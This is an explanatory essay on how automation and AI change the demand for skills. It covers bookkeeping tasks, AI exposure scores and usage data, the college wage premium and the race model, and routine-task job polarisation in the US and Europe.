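# Automation and Skill Polarisation: How Technology Changes Which Skills Are Valued and Who Can Acquire Them

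## What skills and tasks are, and how economists measure demand for them

Automation is the use of machines or software to do work that people used to do. It changes which abilities employers pay for, and economists have argued about how since at least the 1970s, mostly with data from the United States and western Europe. One possible result is skill polarisation, in which work at the top and bottom of the skill range grows while work in the middle shrinks. Machines may also take over the simple work on which beginners used to learn, so that a skill stays valuable but becomes harder to acquire. This second possibility has drawn a lot of attention since the arrival of generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that writes text and code on request.

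### One bookkeeper, 28 tasks

The US Department of Labor's online database, O*NET, breaks each occupation into tasks. Its entry for bookkeepers, *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, lists 28. A few are old-fashioned, such as operating typewriters, but most are work any small firm needs done. Here are seven, with a rough division of labour between a bookkeeper and an ordinary ledger program.

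| Task | What the program does | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Debit, credit and total accounts | Posts each entry and keeps the totals | Deciding where an unusual payment belongs |
| Calculate interest, discounts and amounts due | The whole calculation | Noticing that someone entered the wrong terms |
| Match order forms with invoices | Pairs the documents whose numbers agree | Ringing the supplier about the others |
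| Reconcile records of bank transactions | Lists the items that differ | Finding out why they differ |
| Prepare trial balances | Produces one on demand | Very little |
| Comply with regulations and company policy | Applies the rates and codes in its settings | Cases that the rules did not foresee |
| Answer questions about accounts | Supplies the figures | The conversation |

Economists define a task as a unit of work that produces output, such as a posted entry or a reconciled statement. A skill is a worker's learned ability to perform particular tasks, and an occupation is a bundle of tasks that employers usually expect one person to do. Software automates tasks, but its effects on skills and occupations have to be examined separately. Although employers no longer pay people to add up columns of figures, the US still had 1,532,400 bookkeeping jobs in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor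 Statistics' *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*.

The middle column of the table consists largely of what economists call routine tasks. David Autor, in *The Labor Market Impacts of Technological Change* (2022), describes these as activities that a set of rules can specify completely, so that a programmer can write them into software. A task can be dull or frequent without being routine in this sense. A hotel cleaner does much the same thing every day, but has to judge that a soda can on the floor is rubbish and that a perfume bottle beside it probably fell there by accident, and for decades nobody could write rules for that judgement.

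Codified knowledge is what people can write down and teach formally, such as the rule that every debit needs a matching credit. People acquire tacit knowledge through practice and by watching others. An experienced bookkeeper, for example, may sense that an invoice is wrong before being able to explain why. The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that we know more than we can tell. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that new clerks often learn by working beside an experienced one. Conventional software could do little with tacit knowledge because a programmer had to spell out each step. Generative AI models learn from examples instead, so the line between routine and non-routine work is no longer a reliable guide to what a machine can do.

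When the tasks in a job change, the skill it requires can rise or fall, depending on how much expertise the remaining tasks demand. A bookkeeper's job is upskilled if it becomes mostly tracing errors and advising clients, and deskilled if software traces the errors and leaves the bookkeeper to scan receipts. The Bureau expects bookkeepers to move towards analysis and advice, but it also expects the number of these jobs to fall by 85,600, or 6%, by 2035.

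### Three claims that sound alike

People who say that technology raises the demand for skill may mean different things, and evidence for one claim is often poor evidence for another.

When economists say that demand for skill has risen, they sometimes mean that demand for more educated workers has grown relative to demand for less educated ones. Autor sets out the basic evidence for this in the US. Since about 1980, the earnings of workers with at least a bachelor's degree have pulled away from those of workers without one, even though graduates' share of hours worked rose from under 15% in 1963 to over 35% in 2017. Job polarisation concerns occupations ranked by pay, and means that the employment shares of high-paid and low-paid jobs grow while the share of middle-paid jobs falls. Claims about upskilling and deskilling compare a single occupation with itself some years earlier.

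Any of these can happen without the others. If hospitals expand and hire more doctors, demand for educated workers rises even though no job has changed. Bookkeeping is a middle-wage occupation, with median pay of $50,670 against $50,980 for all American workers, so its shrinkage fits the claim that middle-wage jobs are disappearing. But the remaining bookkeepers' work has probably become harder.

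### Inferring demand from pay and headcount

Economists cannot observe demand for skills directly. Statistical agencies record how many people work in an occupation and what they earn, but both numbers depend on supply as well as demand.

A little algebra separates the two. Write w for the logarithm of the wage and L for the logarithm of employment, so that small changes read as percentages. Employers' demand is L = D − ηw and workers' supply is L = S + εw. The elasticity η is the percentage by which employers cut employment when pay rises by 1%, and ε is the percentage by which the number of willing and qualified workers grows. D and S stand for everything else, such as new software or a new licensing rule. Rearranging, and writing Δ for a change over time:

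ΔD = ΔL + ηΔw

ΔS = ΔL − εΔw

Because both elasticities are positive, D must have risen if pay and employment rise together, whatever the size of η. If pay rises while employment falls, S must have fallen, and whether D rose or fell depends on η. If pay falls while employment rises, S must have risen.

Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, estimate that the number of bookkeepers fell from 1.62 million in 1980 to 1.11 million in 2018, while their average real pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17 an hour. The employment figures come from census data, which give a lower count than the Bureau's tally of jobs. Because pay rose as employment fell, supply contracted. Autor and Thompson argue that computers removed the simpler tasks and left those that demand more expertise, so fewer people can do the job.

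In a footnote, Autor and Thompson acknowledge another possible explanation, that software made each clerk so productive that employers needed fewer. Their model excludes this by assuming that customers respond strongly when an occupation's output gets cheaper, which means a high η. The explanation deserves fuller treatment. In logs, bookkeepers' employment fell by 0.38 and their pay rose by 0.33, so demand for them held up only if η was above roughly 1.15. Across all US occupations, employment grew by 49% and hourly pay by 20% over the same years, according to the slides for a March 2026 lecture on their work. For demand for bookkeepers to have kept pace with demand for other workers, η would have had to exceed five, so it very probably fell behind. But falling demand alone would have lowered bookkeepers' relative pay, which rose, so the supply of bookkeepers must also have contracted.

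Average pay in an occupation can also mislead, because it can rise without anyone getting a raise if the lowest-paid workers leave. This could happen among accounting clerks, since ledger software does the entry-level work of posting transactions and adding up accounts.

By contrast, employment of taxi drivers was 40% above its 1980 level in 2000 and 249% above it in 2018. Their pay fell about 5% relative to other occupations, which suggests a large influx of new drivers.

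### Scoring exposure to AI

Wage and employment data arrive slowly, and for a young technology researchers wanted something faster. They went back to the task lists.

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, produced the scores on which much of the later research rests. The team, mostly at OpenAI, asked whether access to a large language model (the type of system behind ChatGPT) would cut the time a task takes by at least half, with no loss of quality. The label E0 means no. E1 means yes, with the chatbot alone. E2 means that the chatbot alone would not do it, but that extra software built on top of it could. GPT-4 rated all 19,265 tasks in the O*NET database; human annotators rated broader work activities and a subset of the tasks. An occupation's score is then a weighted share of its tasks, with those marked as core counting double. There are three versions:

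α = E1

β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

ζ = E1 + E2

The bookkeeper in the earlier example has 13 core tasks, which count double, and 15 supplemental ones, so the weights add up to 41. If a rater gives E1 to four core and three supplemental tasks, E2 to six core and eight supplemental tasks, and E0 to the rest, then α is 11/41, or 0.27, β is 0.51 and ζ is 0.76. The bookkeeper's exposure is therefore light, moderate or heavy depending on which of the three measures is used.

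The real results are just as sensitive. By the human ratings, 3% of US workers have more than half their tasks exposed under α, and up to 49% do under ζ. The most quoted figure, 19%, comes from β, which gives half credit for software that does not yet exist. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) point out in *Who Counts as Exposed?* that no data can settle whether half credit is right. They re-rated the tasks for a 2026 system that can browse the web and use office software through the worker's own access, then adjusted the result to observed use. Their index counts fewer exposed workers than the 2023 scores do at half credit, but more when only direct exposure counts.

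The raters are another weak point. GPT-4 and the humans agreed on E1 about 81% of the time, but the correlation between their ratings was only 0.22. Agreement was high because most tasks are not E1, and it is easy to agree about those. The annotators knew language models well but did not come from the occupations they were judging, a weakness that Eloundou and colleagues admit. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a replication by Yin and co-authors, who gave the same rubric to three newer models and found that mean exposure differed by a factor of 3.6. Disagreement was worst for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental with physical work. These jobs rely heavily on tacit knowledge, which a list of separate tasks captures badly.

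### Counting actual use

Another approach is to look at what people do with AI. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, publishes an Economic Index that matches samples of Claude conversations to tasks on the same official list and sorts the conversations by how the user works with the model. Anthropic (2026) classes a conversation as automation if Claude completes the task with little or no input from the user. Examples include an instruction to translate a document, and a request to edit an email followed by a request to make it more casual. Complementary use, which the company calls augmentation, covers conversations in which the user learns something, works through a task step by step with Claude or gets feedback.

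The split between automation and complementary use depends heavily on the channel. In the September 2025 edition, Anthropic found automation patterns in 77% of business use through its programming interface, compared with about 50% of use on the Claude website. By January 2026, complementary use made up slightly more than half of website conversations.

Anthropic's researchers also turn these data into a measure of "observed exposure". A task scores zero unless it has at least 100 recorded uses and a β of at least 0.5 from the 2023 ratings. If it passes both tests, its score is

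0.5 + 0.5 × (automated share of use)

so a task that people only ever do together with Claude scores 0.5 and a fully automated one scores 1. The β test is a problem. About 44% of tasks fail it, by the count in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), and these score zero however often people use Claude for them. For this reason *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a study of working conditions and exposure, does not accept such hybrid scores as independent evidence that workers have adopted AI.

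A zero is also hard to interpret. Only 7.6% of the tasks that Mouchel and colleagues matched had a positive score. People may do the others without AI, or with ChatGPT or a specialist accounting product, whose use Anthropic cannot see. The pattern of use on one platform shifts quickly too. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) relates Claude use to the government's projections of employment growth from 2024 to 2034. The coefficient is +43 (standard error 34) with use data from December 2024 and −68 (standard error 29) with data from February 2026.

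Anthropic also cannot be sure what job a user holds. If a café owner uses Claude to reconcile the month's bank transactions, the conversation matches a bookkeeper's task, although no bookkeeper took part and the café may have stopped paying for one.

Neither the 2023 ratings nor the usage data measure demand for labour. Eloundou and colleagues say their scores do not separate tasks where AI helps a worker from tasks where it replaces one. The usage data do make that distinction, but only for a conversation, and a firm whose staff hand whole tasks to Claude might employ fewer people or take on more work. Jobs with similar exposure to computerisation had different outcomes. Bookkeepers and inventory clerks both did plenty of routine work in 1980, so an exposure score would have grouped them together. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) reports that bookkeepers' wages rose by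 39% and their employment fell by 32%, while inventory clerks' wages fell by 13% and their employment grew by 175%.

Exposure scores also don't distinguish between junior and senior workers in the same occupation. All 28 bookkeeping tasks are listed in one entry, whether a trainee or an experienced bookkeeper does them. Software that could only post transactions and total accounts would give the occupation a modest score, but it could still replace most of a trainee's work.

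## Why pay for educated workers rose: skill-biased technological change

American graduates' pay has risen relative to everyone else's since about 1980, even though graduates have become more plentiful, which should have narrowed the gap. The college wage premium, the gap between average pay with and without a degree, rose from 39% in 1980 to 79% in 2000, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *What happened to the college wage premium*, an article about Bengali, Valletta and Zhao's *Explaining Stagnation in the College Wage Premium* (2025).

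By the algebra in the previous section, if a group's pay and numbers both rise, demand for it must have risen too. Most economists attribute the rise in demand for educated workers to skill-biased technological change, meaning technological change that raises demand for more educated workers relative to less educated ones. They infer this from wages and headcounts using a model, so the conclusion depends heavily on how reliable the model is.

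### A model with two kinds of worker

The standard version of this explanation comes from Katz and Murphy's *Changes in Relative Wages, 1963-1987* (1992). They used 25 years of data from a large government household survey, covering about 1.4 million workers, and treated all labour as a mix of two kinds, college and high school. A worker with some college but no degree counted as 0.69 of a high school worker and 0.29 of a college graduate, because that group's pay had moved with the pay of the other two in roughly those proportions.

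Call the two quantities of labour C and H. Output is

Y = (θc × C^ρ + θh × H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The θ terms describe how productive the current technology makes each kind of worker. Competing employers pay each kind what an extra hour of its work adds to output. Dividing one wage by the other and taking logs gives

log(wc/wh) = log(θc/θh) − (1/σ) × log(C/H)

If D stands for σ × log(θc/θh), this becomes

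log(wc/wh) = (1/σ) × [D − log(C/H)]

So the log premium is relative demand minus relative supply, both in logs, divided by σ. Skill-biased technological change is a rise in D.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily employers swap one kind of worker for another when relative wages change. If every ten technicians needed exactly one engineer, σ would be zero and a few surplus engineers would sharply lower engineers' pay. If the two could do each other's jobs equally well, σ would be very large and extra engineers would barely affect the premium they earn over technicians.

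D is unobservable, so Katz and Murphy assumed that it grew along a straight line and let a regression find the slope:

log premium = −0.709 × log relative supply + 0.033 × year + constant

The two economists' estimate of σ is 1/0.709, or 1.41. A rise of 10 log points (roughly 10%) in the relative supply of graduates lowers the premium by about 7 log points. The standard error on the 0.709 is 0.150, so the data are compatible with any σ from about 1 to 2.4. The economists said they were "somewhat skeptical" of an estimate from 25 annual observations that are not independent.

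Suppose demand for graduates grows by 3.5 log points a year and supply by 2.5. The premium rises by (3.5 − 2.5)/1.41, or about 0.7 log points a year, which adds up to 14 over two decades. If supply growth rises to 4.5 while demand growth stays at 3.5, the premium falls by 0.7 a year, even though technology favours graduates as much as before.

Something like this happened in the 1970s. The table gives Katz and Murphy's figures for the change in real weekly pay, in log points, and compares growth in the relative supply of graduates with its average over the whole period.

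| Period | Growth in relative supply | Graduates' pay | High school graduates' pay | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963–1971 | Below average | +25.5 | +16.7 | +8.8 |
| 1971–1979 | Above average | −10.1 | +1.4 | −11.5 |
| 1979–1987 | Below average | +7.7 | −4.0 | +11.7 |

The Vietnam War caused part of the surge in the supply of college graduates, because young men could defer the draft by enrolling in college. The Harvard economist Richard Freeman concluded from the falling college wage premium that too many people were getting degrees, an argument he made in his 1976 book *The Overeducated American*, according to a column in Jewish World Review. Within a few years, college-going had slowed and the premium was rising fast.

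### The race between education and technology

The idea behind the model is older. As Autor recounts, the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen noticed in 1974 that the pay of highly educated workers in the Netherlands had risen for decades despite vast increases in their number. He described a race between technology, which raises the demand for skill, and schooling, which raises the supply. Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz used the same image in their 2008 book *The Race between Education and Technology*, and a version of the model can broadly account for educational inequality in the US over nearly two centuries.

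In this model, if demand for educated workers keeps growing, each generation has to be better educated than the last to stop the premium from rising. If a country sent half its young people to college every year for decades, its premium would eventually rise, because graduates' share of the workforce would level off while demand for them kept growing.

The model does not explain why technology should favour graduates, and technology has not always done so. Goldin and Katz found that early factories mostly needed less skilled workers, and that demand for educated ones grew later, when manufacturers adopted continuous processes with complicated machinery. *New Technologies and Inequality* (2025) summarises another explanation, by Krusell and co-authors, in which equipment got much cheaper from the 1970s and graduates had an advantage in using it. Autor considers that theory refuted.

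Daron Acemoglu proposed in the late 1990s that the supply of graduates influences which technologies are developed, an idea called directed technical change. When graduates are plentiful, tools for them have a larger market, so inventors make more of these tools, which raises demand for graduates. Prices have the opposite effect, because goods made by scarce workers sell for more, which makes it attractive to invent tools for those workers. The market effect is stronger than the price effect if σ, the elasticity of substitution between graduates and other workers, is above 1.

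In the simplest version of Acemoglu's model, every 1% rise in the relative supply of graduates eventually raises relative demand for them by (σ − 1)²%. With σ at 1.41, demand rises by only 0.17%, so extra graduates still lower the premium, though slightly less than they otherwise would. With σ above 2, demand rises by more than supply, so sending more people to college eventually widens the pay gap. (The threshold is lower if past inventions make similar ones easier.) The American sequence seems to support the theory, since a glut of graduates in the 1970s came before a boom in software for office workers. But a σ above 2 is a demanding condition. Katz and Murphy's estimate does not meet it, while the 2.5 that Bengali and colleagues get for 1961 to 1996, with a model that also allows for age and sex, does. The stronger prediction, that more graduates raise the premium, also fits poorly with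 the period after 2000, when the supply of graduates kept growing and the premium stalled.

### Did computers do it?

D is set to whatever value makes the model fit the wages, so attributing its growth to technology takes further evidence. Falling union membership, a minimum wage that lagged behind prices and competition from imports could all have held down the pay of less educated workers.

Katz and Murphy found that shifts in employment between industries and occupations, such as when hospitals expand and steel mills close, explained about a third of the rise in demand for educated workers. Trade had little effect until the large deficits of the 1980s, and even then its effect was small compared with the growth in the supply of graduates. The remaining two thirds of the rise in demand occurred within industries and occupations, where new technology is a plausible cause.

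Computers were the obvious candidate for the technology that had raised educated workers' pay. In *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure*, Krueger (1991) compared people who used a computer at work with otherwise similar people who did not, and found that the users earned 10 to 15% more. Because graduates were more likely to use computers, their spread could account for a third to a half of the 1980s rise in the return to education.

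Employers do not hand out computers at random, however. In *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited*, DiNardo and Pischke ran the same kind of comparison on three large German surveys and found a computer premium much like the American one. They also found large premiums for workers who used calculators, telephones, pens or pencils, and for those who sat while working. Giving workers pencils would not raise their wages; people in well-paid jobs are more likely to use pencils and to work sitting down. The same is probably true of computers, so much of Krueger's premium may reflect the kind of worker who got one.

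The pencil objection badly damaged the method. Spitz-Oener (2007) wrote in *The Returns to Pencil Use Revisited* that research on computers and wages effectively stopped after it. It did less damage to the theory, because computers could raise demand for graduates throughout a firm without raising the pay of the particular workers who used them. NBER's *How Has Computer Use Changed the Labor Market?*, a summary of research on the years up to 1993, describes industries with heavy computer use as having reorganised their work in ways that favoured educated workers. The pencil objection has less force against this industry-level evidence, although the industries that computerised fastest may have differed from the others in ways that would have led them to hire graduates anyway.

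### Objections about timing

David Card and John DiNardo argued in 2002 that the timing of the rise in inequality does not fit the theory of skill-biased technological change. US wage inequality rose sharply in the early 1980s and then levelled off in the 1990s, while computers kept improving and spreading. According to the NBER, only a quarter of workers used a keyboard on the job in 1984, against nearly half in 1993. *Computers and the Wage Structure* similarly argues that most of the growth in inequality since 1979 came too early for computers to have been the main cause. Card and DiNardo also doubted that the theory could explain why women's pay gained on men's, or why the pay premium for educated workers rose so much more among the young.

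Supporters of the race model have a partial answer. Most inequality is between people with the same education, so overall inequality can move differently from the college premium. Pay gaps among similar workers had been widening since the early 1970s, when the premium was falling. The premium also kept rising through the 1990s. In the model, a slowdown in college-going is enough to make the premium rise suddenly, even without a burst of invention.

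The jump among the young fits this answer reasonably well. Katz and Murphy found that, among workers with up to five years' experience, the ratio of college graduates' pay to high school graduates' pay fell from 1.61 in 1969 to 1.44 in 1979, then rose to 1.82 in 1987. The ratio changed much less among older workers. Card and Thomas Lemieux explained this difference by treating older and younger graduates as imperfect substitutes. When fewer young people finish college, young graduates become scarce first, and employers cannot easily replace them with older ones.

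But this defence makes it harder to credit the personal computer. If demand grew at much the same pace in the 1960s as in the 1980s, the PC cannot have driven that growth, and "technology" becomes a name for a long trend whose causes go back well before the office PC. The wage data also allow for a real acceleration in demand in the 1980s. Katz and Murphy worked out the path of D for several values of σ. If σ is 1 or less, demand grew fairly steadily. If σ is 4, demand growth slowed sharply in the 1970s and then sped up in the 1980s. The case for a computer revolution in demand therefore depends partly on the value of σ, which is hard to estimate precisely from the data. The straight-line model also fits worst from the late 1970s to the early 1980s, the years in dispute. Weaker unions and a falling real minimum wage may well help explain wages in that period.

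The basic model does not explain why some workers' real wages fell. In that model, technology makes some workers more productive and leaves the others no worse off, so it should not lower anyone's real wage. Autor reports that between 1979 and 2017 the real weekly earnings of American men with only a high school diploma fell by 21%, and those of men who had not finished high school fell by 25%. Men with postgraduate degrees gained 43%. Women gained at every level of education, though the least educated gained very little. A growing supply of less educated workers could have caused the losses among men, but these workers' share of the workforce was shrinking. Economists needed a model in which machines take tasks away from people, and the later account of routine work supplied one.

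### The premium stops growing

Bengali and colleagues estimate that the raw premium has stayed between 67% and 80% since about 2000, declining slightly until just before the pandemic. When they fitted the simple race model to data from 1961–1996 and projected it forward, it overpredicted the 2023 premium by about 25 log points.

They repaired it by allowing both the pace of skill-biased change and σ to vary over time. They found that the pace slowed, while σ rose from about 2.5 in the early period to about 6 from 1997 to 2023, which would mean that employers now find it much easier to swap graduates and high school workers. They conclude that demand for graduates began to push the premium down around 2010. As evidence, they cite the fall since 2010 in job advertisements asking for a degree relative to those asking for a high school diploma.

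The evidence for a slowdown in demand growth is more convincing than the new estimate of σ. That estimate comes from a coefficient of −0.168 with a standard error of 0.071, which is compatible with a σ anywhere from about 3 to more than 30. Such imprecision is to be expected when the premium barely moves, because there is little variation from which to estimate its response to supply. The two changes to the model also overlap, since a higher σ automatically shrinks the yearly boost that technology gives to the premium. That boost falls to a quarter of its earlier size, but multiplying it by σ to recover growth in demand gives a smaller fall, from about 5 log points a year to about 3. The slowdown is therefore real, but milder than the headline coefficient suggests.

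*The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change* (Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo, 2026) uses texts to measure the skills that technologies demand as they age. New technologies need a lot of skill at first and less later on, presumably because firms simplify them and work out how to teach them. The flow of new technologies sped up in the 1970s and tapered off in the 2000s, which may explain why technology became less favourable to graduates. In the paper's model, these changes raise the premium by 32% before it starts to fall in the 2010s. The premium also rises first for young workers and later for older ones, which was one of the patterns that Card and DiNardo thought the theory could not explain. On this view, the premium depends on how much new technology is in use, and it could rise again if generative AI demands skill in its early years.

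Another possibility is that the ability of graduates changed while the price of their skills did not. *The College Premium Rollercoaster and the Rebound of Lifetime Wage Growth*, which models American pay from 1940 to 2020, attributes most of the premium's movement to differences in how capable successive generations of workers were. Katz and Murphy had considered this explanation for their own period and rejected it, because the premium moved in much the same way within generations as it did overall, and someone who graduated in 1965 did not become a worse graduate by 1979. Their argument is a good one for the 1970s and 1980s, but it doesn't cover the decades since, in which the share of people going to college has grown a great deal.

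### The figures for 2022 to 2026

Estimates differ on whether the college wage premium has risen or fallen since the pandemic. The San Francisco Fed's *Falling College Wage Premiums by Race and Ethnicity* (2023) found a notable fall, which it attributed to faster raises for high school graduates in a tight job market. Bengali and colleagues found a slight rise up to 2023. They suggest the difference may arise because they calculated weekly pay from annual earnings, while other researchers use hourly pay from the monthly survey.

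In the newest estimates, José Azar, Mireia Giné and Javier Sanz-Espín use the monthly survey and find that the log college wage premium fell from 0.626 in 2022 to 0.575 in 2026, or from about 87% to 78% in ordinary percentages. They calculate that relative demand for graduates fell outright, the first sustained fall in a series that begins in 1914. Their abstract is reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026).

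That last claim depends on the model. With σ at 1.41, a drop of 5.1 log points in the premium means supply outgrew demand by 7.2 log points over the four years, so demand shrank only if the relative supply of graduates grew by less than 1.8 log points a year. With a higher σ, the implied fall in demand would be much larger. The drop in the premium does not depend on the model, but it covers only a few recent years, and medians move less. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *25 years of flat wages* (2026), a blogger's calculation from official figures, gives real median weekly pay of $1,587 in 2000 and $1,580 in 2025 for workers with only a bachelor's degree, against $968 and $980 for those with only a high school diploma. On that measure, the premium fell from 64% to 61% over 25 years.

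Azar and his co-authors found that wages after 2022 grew more slowly in occupations with high AI exposure, which employ a disproportionate share of graduates. From these two facts, they link about 28% of the latest fall in the graduate wage premium to AI exposure, or roughly 1.4 of the 5.1 log points, though they describe the pattern as noncausal. A post on Marginal Revolution expresses doubt that AI is driving the change at all but gives no reason.

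The older trend is the main reason for caution. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) points out that the premium had already stopped rising before generative AI arrived, so a dip after 2022 proves little by itself. Barış Kaymak, an adviser at the Cleveland Fed, makes a similar point about graduates' chances of finding work, which started to decline around 2000. He argues in Business Journal Daily's *Job advantage for college grads shrinks, economic adviser says* that AI cannot explain a trend that old, although it might have sped it up. AI could plausibly have contributed, but most of the fall needs another explanation even if the whole 28% is causal.

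The average graduate pay premium across workers of all ages is also slow to reflect a change that begins with new recruits. *Practice Makes Perfect* cites an estimate by the economist David Deming that the premium is 27% at age 25 and 60% at age 55, mainly because graduates move into professional jobs where pay rises faster with time on the job. Graduates therefore receive much of the financial benefit of a degree decades after graduating.

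*The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (2026), a second paper by Azar and his co-authors, compares occupations. Moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of AI exposure is associated with 4.9% lower average wages and no detectable change in employment. Lower pay for the same number of workers implies weaker demand for them. In a separate set of job postings and employment records, the same increase in exposure is associated with 10.8% lower starting wages.

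## How automating routine work shrank middle-paid jobs

The race model divides workers into graduates and everyone else, so it can describe the pay gap between them but not what happens to middle-paid jobs. In the US and western Europe, the jobs that declined in recent decades were mostly middle-paid factory, clerical, administrative and sales jobs. Professional and managerial work grew, as did low-paid work such as cleaning, catering and care.

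In the race model, new technology never lowers anyone's real pay, even with a third group of workers added. *Skills, Tasks and Technologies* (Acemoglu and Autor, 2010) argues that a model needs machines that take over some of the work of typists and machine operators to produce pay losses for middle-paid workers.

### What computers replaced

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, sorted work by whether a computer could do it. They compared the computer to the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns by following instructions punched into cards. Like the loom, the computers firms were then buying followed instructions, so they could do any task for which somebody had written down every step.

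| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| Information work | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service. Computers replace workers. | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, selling, managing people. Computers make workers more productive. |
| Manual work | Sorting, repetitive assembly. Computers replace workers. | Cleaning, truck driving. Computers make little difference. |

The driving force in their theory is the price of computing, which had by then fallen more than a trillion-fold in real terms. Output is

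Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β

where R is routine work done by people, C is routine work done by computers, N is non-routine work, and β is the share of income that goes to non-routine work. R and C are simply added together, which means that a firm does not care whether a person or a computer adds up a column of figures. A person therefore cannot charge more for a unit of routine work than a computer costs. If computing gets 1% cheaper, pay for a unit of routine work falls by 1%, and the ratio of non-routine to routine pay rises by 1/β%, or 2% if β is a half. People who can do both kinds of work switch to the non-routine kind. The economy ends up doing more calculation than before, with fewer people calculating.

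Computers cost the same in every industry, so the theory implies that industries with a lot of routine work should buy more of them, and they did. If one industry's share of routine work in 1960 was ten percentage points higher than another's, the share of its workers using computers in 1997 was about 13 points higher. But routine work explained only about a tenth of the variation between industries in computer adoption, so firms had other reasons to buy computers too.

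To measure tasks, the economists used the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, a predecessor of O*NET, for which government examiners had visited workplaces and scored more than 12,000 occupations on 44 characteristics. The economists chose one characteristic to represent each kind of task, ranked jobs by their scores on it, and set the 1960 average at 50.

| Kind of task | Score used | 1970 | 1998 |
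|---|---|---|---|
| Non-routine analytic | Mathematical reasoning | 51.9 | 58.7 |
| Non-routine interactive | Directing and planning activities | 50.7 | 62.2 |
| Routine cognitive | Working to set limits or standards | 53.1 | 44.4 |
| Routine manual | Finger dexterity | 53.5 | 49.2 |
| Non-routine manual | Eye, hand and foot coordination | 46.2 | 41.3 |

Both kinds of routine work had grown in the 1960s, before many firms had computers. From the 1970s on, industries that computerised quickly moved away from routine work faster than others did, but the economists found no significant link between computerisation and this shift in the 1960s. Among workers with just a high school diploma, the shift was concentrated in the same industries, so it was not only a result of hiring more college graduates.

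Some of the change also took place within jobs that kept the same titles. In 1976, a government careers handbook described secretaries as relieving their employers of routine duties, and listed typing and shorthand among their tasks. By 2000, it described them as training new staff and doing research on the internet.

The scores are crude, since surgery also requires dexterous fingers but is not routine work. When the team combined each score with several similar ones, the link between computers and the decline of routine cognitive work was statistically significant only in the 1990s.

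Autor and colleagues state in their abstract that their model can explain 60% of the growth in relative demand for graduates between 1970 and 1998, but the calculation behind that figure covers only 1980 to 1998. It also includes changes within occupations, which account for almost 40% of the computers' contribution. Computers explain 20 to 25% of the growth over the whole period from 1970 if only movement between occupations is counted. Both estimates treat computer adoption as an outside cause, although firms may buy computers because they are already reorganising their work. Autor and colleagues describe the exercise as mainly illustrative.

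The last row of the table shows that non-routine manual work, such as cleaning and driving, also shrank. This fits poorly with later findings that low-paid jobs grew. The 2003 paper explained why routine work declined, but it neither predicted nor found that growth.

### Three kinds of worker on one line of tasks

Acemoglu and Autor built the model that connects routine work to the middle of the pay range. It places every task in the economy on a line from 0 to 1 in order of complexity, with cleaning a room near 0, processing an invoice in the middle and designing a bridge near 1. In the model, buyers spend the same amount on each task.

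Workers have low, medium or high skill, and any of them can do any task. But as tasks become more complex, medium-skilled workers gain a greater advantage over low-skilled workers, and high-skilled workers over medium-skilled ones. Economists call this comparative advantage. Employers give each task to whoever can do it most cheaply, so low-skilled workers do the tasks below a complexity cut-off I_L, high-skilled workers do those above a higher cut-off I_H, and medium-skilled workers do those in between. At each cut-off, the two neighbouring groups cost the same per unit of work.

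Since spending is the same on every task, each group's share of total income equals its share of the tasks. If L, M and H are the numbers of workers, the w's are their wages and Y is total output, then

w_L × L = I_L × Y

w_M × M = (I_H − I_L) × Y

w_H × H = (1 − I_H) × Y

Suppose machines become the cheapest way to do a block of tasks in the middle, of width b. The medium group's share drops to I_H − I_L − b. Medium-skilled workers now compete for fewer tasks, so their wage falls. They become cheap enough to take work from the groups on either side, so I_L falls and I_H rises.

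In the following example, the three groups are equal in size, machines take 15% of all tasks, and output grows from 100 to 125.

| Group | Share of tasks before | Share after | Income before | Income after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-skilled | 20% | 17% | 20.0 | 21.3 |
| Medium-skilled | 35% | 25% | 35.0 | 31.3 |
| High-skilled | 45% | 43% | 45.0 | 53.8 |
| Machines | 0% | 15% | 0.0 | 18.8 |

The medium group loses 11% in real terms even though the economy is a quarter larger, while the low-skilled gain 6% and the high-skilled 19%. Acemoglu and Autor prove that the medium group always loses relative to both of the others, but the low-skilled do not always gain in absolute terms. If more of the displaced workers had moved down and fewer had moved up, leaving the low-skilled with only 15.5% of tasks, low-skilled income would have fallen to 19.4. Acemoglu and Autor think it plausible that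 displaced clerks and machine operators compete more with cleaners than with managers, in which case the gap between the top and the bottom also widens.

Acemoglu and Autor assume that machines will take the middle tasks, rather than deriving this from their model, because clerical and production workers happened to do most of the routine work in this period. In the same model, a machine that was good at the most complex tasks would hurt high-skilled workers.

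### Job polarisation in Britain, Europe and the US

Goos and Manning (2007), in *Lousy and lovely jobs*, found that the best-paid and worst-paid occupations in Britain had both increased their shares of employment since 1975. Skill-biased technological change can explain the growth at the top, but it should also have shrunk the worst-paid jobs. Goos and Manning concluded that the automation of routine work was a better explanation, though probably not the only one. Changes in the mix of jobs can widen pay gaps even if no job's pay changes. They estimated that job polarisation explains half of the growth in the gap between the 90th percentile of pay and the median, and a third of the growth in the gap between the median and the 10th percentile.

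Goos, Manning and Anna Salomons extended the analysis to 16 western European countries between 1993 and 2010. Middle-paid occupations lost roughly nine percentage points of employment share, while high-paid occupations gained nearly six and low-paid ones nearly four. The Resolution Foundation, a British think tank, reported in *Looking through the hourglass* (2015) that how routine a job was explains these changes well. Autor's slides for *Automation, New Work, and Human Expertise* (2024) include a similar chart for 23 OECD countries from 1995 to 2015. According to Autor's 2022 review, poorer countries do not show the pattern. Computers are less common there and still expensive compared with labour.

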